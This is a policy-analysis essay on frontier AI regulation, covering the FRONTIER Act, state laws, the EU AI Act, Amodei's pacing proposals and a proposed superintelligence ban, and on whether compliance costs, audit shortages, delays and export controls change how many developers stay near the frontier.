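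Other proposals would also have the government check models before release. The AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill's text on congress.wiki counts an open-source release as deployment, which matters because no later order could recall the weights. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed a government review of frontier models.

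### Limits on speed

A developer can pass every test on its current model and still move dangerously fast towards the next one. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, two of which address speed directly.

The more specific of the two principles is a waiting period. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a developer with a substantially more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. The wait is meant to give people time to understand a model before its developer uses it to build a successor. The other principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would require developers to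 meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the remaining three principles as risk assessment before a developer trains a model or uses it internally, independent testing with a government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators embedded in each company. Anthropic has already voluntarily delayed its next training run and begun working with embedded evaluators, a step that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages across the industry. But Amodei called the essay an early outline, so it does not bind anyone.

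Critics quoted by Common Dreams doubt both the plan and its author. Andrew Yoon, of the safety non-profit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

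Charlie Bullock, of the legal think-tank LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but does not trust Anthropic to fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says he will make stronger federal legislation a top priority and wants states to remain largely free to go further.

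David Sacks sees a push for rules too demanding for smaller rivals, while Bullock has almost the opposite complaint, that the push is for a federal law weak enough to protect Anthropic from stricter ones. Both would be regulatory capture, but they would affect the number of developers near the frontier differently, so it matters which bills a company supports.

### Prohibition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

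The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' announcement, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The earlier wording could arguably have covered models already on sale. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity, which would be very hard to test for safely.

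Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Casar also said that the bill would immediately halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. If regulators read that broadly, it would affect every leading developer, since they all use their models to write code and run experiments. The bill would commit the US to seeking international agreements, without which the ban would apply only in the US.

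In September the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will take over in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills still need 60 Senate votes, and Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight, could veto whatever passes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain. A bill with sponsors from both parties, like the FRONTIER Act, seems much more likely to pass than a ban.

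### Regulating models or companies

Most of these rules start with training compute to decide whom they cover. Compute is convenient because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before they start, and regulators can check their figures against records of chips and electricity. It has also been a reasonable guide to capability.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argued for regulating large AI companies as entities rather than regulating individual models. A company might qualify by spending a certain amount on AI research and development each year. One of their reasons is that a company's security, its internal use of unreleased models and its general conduct can all create risks that a rule about a single model may miss. For instance, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work outside the final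 training runs that a compute threshold counts.

They also argued that training methods change too quickly for a compute threshold to remain a good guide. If computing capacity keeps growing at its current rate, in three years a training run of 10^26 operations will need only about a sixteenth of the share of new capacity that it needs now, so a fixed threshold may cover many unremarkable models. It may also miss some dangerous models, because better algorithms and distillation let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute.

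The FRONTIER Act counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses while answering questions, which can also make it more capable. The Act omits the compute used to train a stronger model whose answers a follower has copied. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this second gap by covering expensive distilled models even if their own training used little compute.

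Regulators also differ in how far they can adjust their thresholds. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds. That would help if harmless models began to cross them, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models below them.

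A spending threshold should cope better with new training methods as long as it remains expensive to lead. It also covers more developers as the industry grows. A developer that spent $500 million in its first year and quadrupled its spending annually would have spent more than $10 billion in total by the end of its third year. The threshold's main weakness is that a company that gets near the frontier by copying others may build a dangerous model without spending enough to be covered.

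SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act all use a compute threshold to decide which developers are covered, then give larger companies heavier duties. This spares small developers, as well as banks and retailers that spend heavily on AI without training frontier models. But a new company that built a leading model with 10^25 operations would fall outside all three, however rich it became. A purely entity-based rule would cover that company once it was large. Neither approach covers a developer that is both small and efficient, which is a serious gap if most new developers get near the frontier by imitation.

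Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so the table shows which ones the rules probably cover. It includes Amazon and Microsoft, assuming that each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Main requirement | Coverage threshold | Status in December 2026 | Developers probably covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Disclosure | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft |
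| RAISE Act, New York | Disclosure | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Testing and reducing risks | 10^25 operations, or designation | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | At least the twelve on Epoch AI's list, where they offer those models in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Model and incident reports | 10^26 operations | Bill in the House | Same as SB 53, plus any smaller developer above the line |
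| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Annual audit | Also $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Bill in the House | Same as SB 53, plus well-funded start-ups |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier | Licensed verifier | Also $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Bill in the House | Same as SB 53 |
| Amodei's five principles | Testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits | Frontier developers | Outline for legislation | The leading developers |
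| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, then approval; permanent ban on superintelligence | Capability of the system | Bill in Congress | Every developer of advanced AI |

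## How can stricter oversight reduce the number of developers?

Stricter oversight can reduce the number of developers by making market entry more expensive, slower or riskier, or by capping the number directly. Long waits for approval could do far more to keep developers out than the cost of paperwork and testing. That cost gets the most attention, but it is tiny compared with the cost of becoming a frontier developer.

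### A market with room for six

Suppose frontier developers will earn a total of $320 billion, split equally, and each must spend $50 billion to enter. The $320 billion is only an illustration, but $50 billion is roughly realistic for a developer that builds its own data centres, since one gigawatt of capacity costs about $38 billion, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites reports of a plan for a single $100 billion cluster. Individual training runs cost much less. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

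Six developers splitting $320 billion equally would each earn $53.3 billion, which covers the $50 billion cost. If a seventh joined, each would earn only $45.7 billion, so the seventh stays out. If a rule adds the same compliance cost for every developer, the number that can enter is $320 billion divided by the total cost per developer, rounded down.

| Compliance cost per developer | Total cost per developer | Developers that enter | Profit of each |
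|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | 6 | $3.3 billion |
| $1 billion | $51 billion | 6 | $2.3 billion |
| $5 billion | $55 billion | 5 | $9 billion |
| $15 billion | $65 billion | 4 | $15 billion |

A $1 billion cost does not change N, because each of the six developers can absorb up to $3.3 billion. A higher cost pushes one of them out. In a real market, nobody knows exactly how much the weakest developer can absorb, and the amount varies, so the same rule might remove a developer in a bad year but not in a good one.

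The example applies to developers deciding whether to enter. Six developers that had already spent their $50 billion would not leave over a new $5 billion cost, because each could still expect to earn $53.3 billion by staying. N would fall only if one of them failed for another reason and nobody replaced it.

Growth could also hide the effect. If the market doubled to $640 billion, a $15 billion compliance cost would leave room for nine developers. N would rise from six to nine, but it could have reached twelve without the rule.

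### Fixed compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), one of the more detailed estimates for the EU, covers the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models. The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules than those then under negotiation, tried to err on the high side. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that the developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months, and would fail its first outside evaluation and have to pay for a second. With documentation and quality management, the total was about €0.8 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it was about €1.4 million.

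These figures show how a fixed cost burdens smaller developers. The larger model requires about 33 times as much investment (€2 billion compared with €61 million), but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. Compliance therefore costs 1.34% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07% in the larger one. Even 1.34% of $50 billion is only $670 million, too little to change N in the example.

The final Act differs from the draft, and The Future Society did not count the cost of delay. But even if its cost estimate for the larger model were a thousand times too low, the sixth developer would still enter.

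*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives a much higher figure, reporting that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 estimate for AI systems, made before the Act had separate duties for general-purpose models. The percentage makes little sense for a frontier developer, because the cost of documenting and testing a system does not grow in proportion to its training budget. If it did apply, 17% of $50 billion would be $8.5 billion, enough to remove one of the six developers.

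Estimates for American frontier rules are less reliable. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unsigned and unverified document on a chatbot's website, contains a guess that the RAISE Act would take a developer 2,100 to 2,800 hours of work in the first year. At a generous $500 an hour, that is at most $1.4 million. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, used four language models to estimate that a much broader bill on automated decisions would cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but both are less than 1/500 of the $3.3 billion that matters in the example.

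Thorough outside inspection costs more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluators who will work inside Anthropic. For Anthropic, that is at least $200 million a year, or about 0.5% of what it spends on compute and infrastructure. For a developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test for the top tier, the same sum would be 6% of annual AI spending, though a smaller developer would probably need fewer evaluators.

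### Delay before revenue

A developer waiting for permission to sell a model still has to pay for chips, staff and debt. Suppose an entrant in the example spends $28 billion a year on these. A six-month wait then costs it $14 billion. With $1 billion of direct compliance costs, the total is $15 billion, which leaves room for only four developers. Any wait longer than a month would keep the sixth one out.

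This overstates the harm to a developer that already has models on sale, because it can use its chips to serve customers or run experiments while the testers work. A first-time entrant has no older product to sell. If every developer waits equally long, the entrant does not fall further behind the leaders, but it may run out of money before they do.

Current American and EU safety laws impose no such wait. The FRONTIER Act would impose one only through an emergency order. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, argues that such an order would do more than delay a small developer, because investors would leave and engineers would take other jobs before the case closed.

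That seems right for a company with one important model. But orders should be rare, since the risk must be imminent. The developer could also ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

### Too few verifiers

A law that sets no waiting period can also cause delay if it requires developers to hire approved verifiers and there are too few of them. Amuse on X compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months.

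*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why verifiers might be scarce. A single audit may need experts in bioweapons, cybersecurity and the alignment of AI systems with their makers' intentions. Auditors also have much less money than the companies they examine, and a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn in fees, so they might turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and in January 2026 they judged that the two most demanding were not yet feasible. A law requiring either would have worked as a ban until the methods improved.

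Independence requirements would further shrink the supply of evaluators. There are good reasons for them, since an evaluator with other business at stake may be lenient. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A consultancy that also earns money by installing a developer's models for clients might not qualify.

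The FRONTIER Act's drafters anticipated some of these problems. Licensed verifiers could subcontract specialised work and would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers.

The bill's deadlines could still hurt latecomers. Suppose there are three licensed verifiers, each able to serve two developers, and six developers sign up in the first year. A seventh that reached the top tier later would have 90 days to hire a verifier, but none would have room. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives allows a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire one, or up to $365 million a year. Officials might not enforce the penalty during a shortage, but an investor could not count on that.

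The bill's immunity covers only licensed verifiers, so the auditors that middle-tier developers hire would still risk lawsuits. State laws will add to the demand for audits. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

There are several ways to increase the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. Amuse on X would require verifiers to publish their waiting times and might let developers take evidence from one verifier to another. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, hopes licensed verifiers will compete with one another. These measures will all take time, so a law that requires audits soon after it passes is more likely to cause a shortage than one that phases them in.

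### Legal uncertainty

Investors can budget for a known cost more easily than for a decision they cannot predict. In the example, the sixth developer expects $53.3 billion in revenue from spending $50 billion. If the chance that a regulator permanently blocks its model is above one in sixteen, its expected revenue falls below $50 billion and investors should refuse to fund it, even if compliance costs nothing.

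American developers have already faced unpredictable government decisions. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. A start-up may lack the money and political contacts that Anthropic and OpenAI have for such negotiations.

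The law scholar Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, worries that vague liability rules would make developers stick to established designs and training methods, even when newer ones might be safer. He compares this to drug development, where clinical trials and unpredictable reviews protect large companies from new rivals. The comparison is imperfect because drug trials would be expensive even if reviews were predictable. But his argument counts against vague rules more than strict ones. A clear statute could require more of developers than a series of improvised orders and still deter fewer investors.

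### Licences and other direct limits

If developers need a licence to train frontier models, the regulator decides how many there can be, and a developer without a licence can't enter by spending more. A testing programme can unintentionally have a similar effect. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for instance, would have the Department of Energy run its compulsory tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If the department had enough staff to test only four models a year, only four could be released.

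Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, listed training licences among the ideas that were difficult to implement at the time, partly because government agencies lacked expertise in AI. That lack of expertise could also make a licensing regime slow.

A licensing body can tightly restrict entry to an industry. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines to fly between states, was created in 1938 and had not admitted a single new major airline by 1971, when the economist George Stigler cited it in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*.

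### Who gains when rivals stay out?

Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that control over entry is one of the main things they want from the state. A few large firms will pay for lobbying because each has a lot to gain, while their customers each lose only a little and mostly don't notice.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, added that a firm can gain from a change that raises its own costs if the change hurts rivals enough. In the entry example, a $1 billion compliance cost lowers each developer's profit from $3.3 billion to $2.3 billion. A $5 billion cost leaves only five developers and raises each one's profit to $9 billion, because they share the revenue that would have gone to the sixth. A selfish incumbent should therefore oppose cheap rules and support expensive ones, as long as it is confident of surviving.

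Malone News, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, cites the American meat industry as a precedent in *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026). It recounts how the large Chicago packers supported federal meat inspection, which helped them sell to Europe, and in 1906 made sure that the Treasury would keep paying the inspectors. Smaller packers then had to meet the same requirements with less money.

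Anthropic wants something similar in one respect. It says funding for embedded evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Public funding would help small developers more than large ones, because it would spare them a fixed cost that large developers can easily afford, though a sceptic could still call it a subsidy.

### The charge against the leading companies

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that rules to control the pace of frontier AI development would "strangle new companies in the cradle" because only rich, established firms could meet them. It suggests that the real targets are open-weight models that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on price. It also describes the Accenture deal as Anthropic paying an evaluator $1 billion, whereas Anthropic describes it as an investment by both companies.

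Amuse on X makes a narrower and stronger argument. It accepts that the FRONTIER Act's tiers would exempt a tiny start-up from the licensing system. But it warns that a few verifiers would decide who could compete, and that a company with $5 billion in revenue could keep one on retainer while a smaller rival waited. It adds that Vice President Vance said in September that he was uneasy about frontier companies themselves asking for the rules.

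The bill's supporters reply that it exempts the companies its critics want to protect. Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models, not start-ups. Those who drafted the EU's code of practice similarly expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers at any time, according to interface, a think tank. Epoch AI's list has twelve developers, which is within that range.

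The FRONTIER Act's direct costs would be a poor way for Anthropic to keep rivals out. To profit from raising rivals' costs, a company needs a rule that burdens its rivals at least as much as itself. The Act would put its heaviest duties on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and lighter ones on most of the developers trying to catch up with them. Audits also cost little compared with training.

The reply is less convincing about the market for verifiers, because a developer that outgrows its exemption would have to queue for a verifier. It also does not cover Amodei's wider proposals, which do not yet have detailed thresholds.

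A start-up may need an audit even if the law exempts it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, and they expect clearer insurance rules to give businesses a financial reason to prefer audited models. A start-up without an audit might then lose its best customers. Outside investment can also end an exemption, because the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending. A start-up that sold a controlling stake to Google would immediately join the top tier.

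### Do thresholds keep firms small?

An exemption for small firms gives them a reason to stay small. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer might likewise find creative ways to count its training compute so that it stays below the threshold.

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and unusually many firms stay just below that size. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that the laws cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Ewens, Xiao and Xu found in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* that American companies similarly cluster just below the share values at which extra disclosure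 and governance rules begin.

The FRONTIER Act's top-tier threshold probably would not stop many serious contenders from growing. A French firm with 49 employees can stay profitable for decades, but a frontier developer that stops growing soon falls behind. To avoid the top tier by limiting its spending, a developer would have to keep its AI spending below about $3.3 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure. It would save perhaps a few hundred million dollars and give up its chance of leading.

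The lower thresholds are easier to avoid. A research company can avoid the annual audit by selling little, and a follower can stay below the compute threshold by copying a stronger model's answers. Thresholds may therefore reduce N at a lag of twelve months, if some followers decide growth isn't worth the trouble, but they should have little effect at 90 days.

### Evidence from other industries

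In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied a rule that did discourage entry. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act tightened pollution rules for cement plants, among others. Cement is expensive to transport, so a few plants supply each region. Ryan modeled how firms decide over time whether to enter, expand or leave, and fitted the model to data on American plants from before and after the amendments.

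Ryan found that the amendments had significantly raised the sunk cost of entry, which is money a firm cannot recover if it leaves. The resulting loss to buyers and producers of cement was between $810 million and $3.2 billion. The usual method, adding up compliance costs for existing plants, would have missed the harm to consumers. It would also have shown incumbents losing, when they gained because they faced fewer new rivals. These figures depend on his model, since nobody can observe how the cement industry would have developed without the amendments.

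The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is closer to AI in subject. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google's and Facebook's, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but they persisted in advertising.

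Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, they estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

Other research finds little or no effect. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, measured regulation of each industry by counting restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules. They checked whether start-up rates had fallen more in industries where regulation had grown more, and concluded that rising regulation could not explain the decline in start-up rates. Word counts are a crude measure, because one sentence creating a licence can matter more than a hundred pages about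 forms. Still, the result is evidence that more rules don't always mean fewer new firms.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median American public company 4.1% of its market value. These costs were substantial, but they explained only a small part of the long fall in the number of public companies.

### What carries over to AI

The app results probably carry over least to frontier developers. Many apps cost little to make and earn little, so even a modest legal bill can exceed everything the developer expects to earn. Frontier developers face enormous entry costs, and their compliance costs are small by comparison. The fall in app entry is therefore a poor guide to how the AI Act will affect N.

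The finding about websites' suppliers may be more useful, because customers as well as regulators pushed out the smaller firms. A hospital or bank worried about liability might similarly choose an audited model from a well-known company. But most of that effect disappeared within months, so a drop in smaller developers' customers just after an AI law takes effect might not last.

Cement resembles frontier AI most closely, with high sunk costs and few competitors, but the two differ in important ways. First, a cement plant has to be near its customers, while an AI developer can train a model in one country and sell it in many others, so a rule in one place does less to protect incumbents there from rivals elsewhere. Second, the Clean Air Act amendments raised the cost of building a new plant, whereas a tiered rule lets a new AI developer avoid the heaviest duties until it is large.

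Ryan's criticism of the usual method does apply to AI. The Future Society calculated what compliance would cost a developer that trains and releases a model, much as an engineer might price filters for an existing cement plant. This calculation leaves out developers that never start because they expect a long wait or cannot find a verifier. To learn how an AI rule affects entry, researchers would need to track new companies' attempts to raise money as well as existing developers' compliance costs.

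## How can stricter oversight leave more developers near the frontier?

A rule that slows the leading developers gives those behind them a chance to catch up. More organisations can then come within a given distance of the frontier, even if nobody founds a new one. Tiered rules make this more likely, because the exemptions that spare smaller developers the cost of compliance also let them keep improving their models while the leaders wait.

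### A six-week stop

Suppose one developer trails the leader by three months and another trails by six. A regulator makes the leader stop for six weeks, and both followers continue at their old pace. Their lags fall to 1.5 and 4.5 months. If "near" means within two months, the number of developers near the frontier, including the leader, rises from one to two.

| | Lag before the stop | Lag after, if followers keep their pace | Lag after, if followers slow to half their pace |
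|---|---|---|---|
| First follower | 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.25 months |
| Second follower | 6 months | 4.5 months | 5.25 months |
| N at a lag of two months | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Benchmarks would reveal this change late. The lags in the table are forward-looking, so they measure how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Most published lags are backward-looking, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. By that measure, the first follower would still be three months behind when the stop ended. Its lag would drop to 1.5 months only three months after the stop began, when it passed the level at which the leader had stopped. A regulator watching benchmarks could easily conclude that the stop had not helped followers.

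For other developers to catch up, the frontier has to slow. If the leader alone stops for six weeks and a rival is only two weeks behind, the rival takes the lead after two weeks and keeps going, so everyone else gains two weeks on the frontier instead of six. One company's restraint may therefore change who leads more than it changes the number of developers near the frontier. A rule that stops all the leaders but none of their followers should raise that number most, while a rule that stops everyone equally leaves the lags unchanged.

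### When followers need the leader

Followers may not be able to keep their old pace when the leader stops. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. If half of a follower's progress depends on the leader's new work, a six-week stop lets the follower close the gap by only three weeks. In the example, N rises only if the first follower can maintain at least two-thirds of its old pace alone.

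The loss would not affect followers immediately, because they could go on copying the leader's existing model while it was still ahead of theirs. It would matter more as they caught up. Hindustan Times compares a follower to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

The effect on the US lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American developers' compute, or on their use of AI for research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that extra compute adds only modestly to the lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times as much compute gives a lead of 13 months. If each doubling adds the same amount, halving American developers' compute would shorten the lead by about three months. If American developers instead kept training but waited longer to release each model, Chinese developers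 would have less to copy, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen.

These arguments apply much less to OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have their own chips and research and are so close to the frontier that they have little to copy. If Anthropic stopped, they could probably keep most of their pace.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026)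 reports that OpenAI had earlier paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks six weeks will make little difference to how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the median delay in the group's model is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

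The estimate is so small because Anthropic delayed only one stage of development. Its staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and use those models to write code, and the January training run can benefit from what they learn. Pre-training also takes up much less of developers' compute than it used to. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that pre-training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic combined fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026.

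Lifland expects more from Amodei's proposed waiting periods. He estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capabilities research would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model, but it is still modest because researchers continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support for Lifland's.

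If the estimate of two to three days is roughly right, followers will get a few days closer to Anthropic in underlying ability, far less than the six weeks in the example. They may appear to gain more for a while if Anthropic's next release comes late.

Outsiders cannot easily check even the length of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The post accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A law requiring such delays would need a clear definition of what has to stop and inspectors who could see training schedules.

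### How development escapes a rule

A rule that binds only some developers can also raise the number near the frontier through leakage, as development shifts to where the rule doesn't apply. An established frontier developer would find it hard to move abroad, because it would need new data centres and would have to persuade its staff to come. It would also still face the EU's rules if it sold there. A start-up that has not yet built anything can choose its country more freely.

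Researchers show little sign of leaving the United States so far. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to Qian. But they stayed during years when American companies had the most compute and few legal limits on using it. A long ban on frontier research could lead more of them to leave.

Foreign developers can also grow without anyone moving abroad, by winning customers who lose access to a domestic model because of a rule. In June 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the day after the Trump administration's restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. The new open-weight model cost less than a tenth as much to run and was beyond the administration's reach, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. This gave customers a good reason to consider Chinese models, but it doesn't show how many switched.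 ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers would necessarily gain the revenue that American developers lost in a slowdown.

Work can also move to developers just under a coverage threshold. Suppose a developer keeps its training runs slightly below 10^26 operations while the leader uses 16 times as much. It would be about 13 months behind on compute alone, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. If distillation recovered half of that, as the institute thinks it does for Chinese developers, the gap would be about six and a half months. The developer would then count towards N at a lag of seven months without crossing the threshold, and a rule that stopped the leader would narrow the gap further.

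### Do chip controls prevent catch-up?

Export controls on chips are meant to stop foreign developers from making full use of the time an American slowdown would give them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that extra power is of little use without advanced chips and memory to turn it into computing.

There is some evidence that the controls work. Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that a lack of compute constrains Chinese developers, especially start-ups. He blamed limited capital as well as export controls, so the controls may be only part of the cause. In November 2026, Z.ai had reportedly pushed back its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

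Other evidence suggests that the controls have not held China back much. War on the Rocks reports that the American lead on Arena, a model leaderboard, shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on another index. By September it had fallen to ninth, the Associated Press reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

Leaderboards can understate the gap between developers. Hindustan Times reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models trailed by about four to six months on tests with published questions but by eight to ten months on private ones. He suspects that Chinese developers, perhaps unwittingly, train their models to do well on the published tests. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

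None of this shows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without controls. They could also rent advanced chips abroad for much of the period, so their progress is mainly evidence about controls with a large loophole. The tighter rules of November 2026 should be a better test. Over a longer period, controls may also help China's own chip industry. DeepSeek, for example, is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

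### Can leaders stop followers from copying?

Chip controls do little against a follower that steals a finished model, because the stolen weights would let it match the leader almost immediately. The follower might still lack the chips to train a successor, but it could use the model for research and generate as many training examples as its computers allowed, without the leader noticing. Mathur reports that Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell from that number whether a determined intelligence service could still get in.

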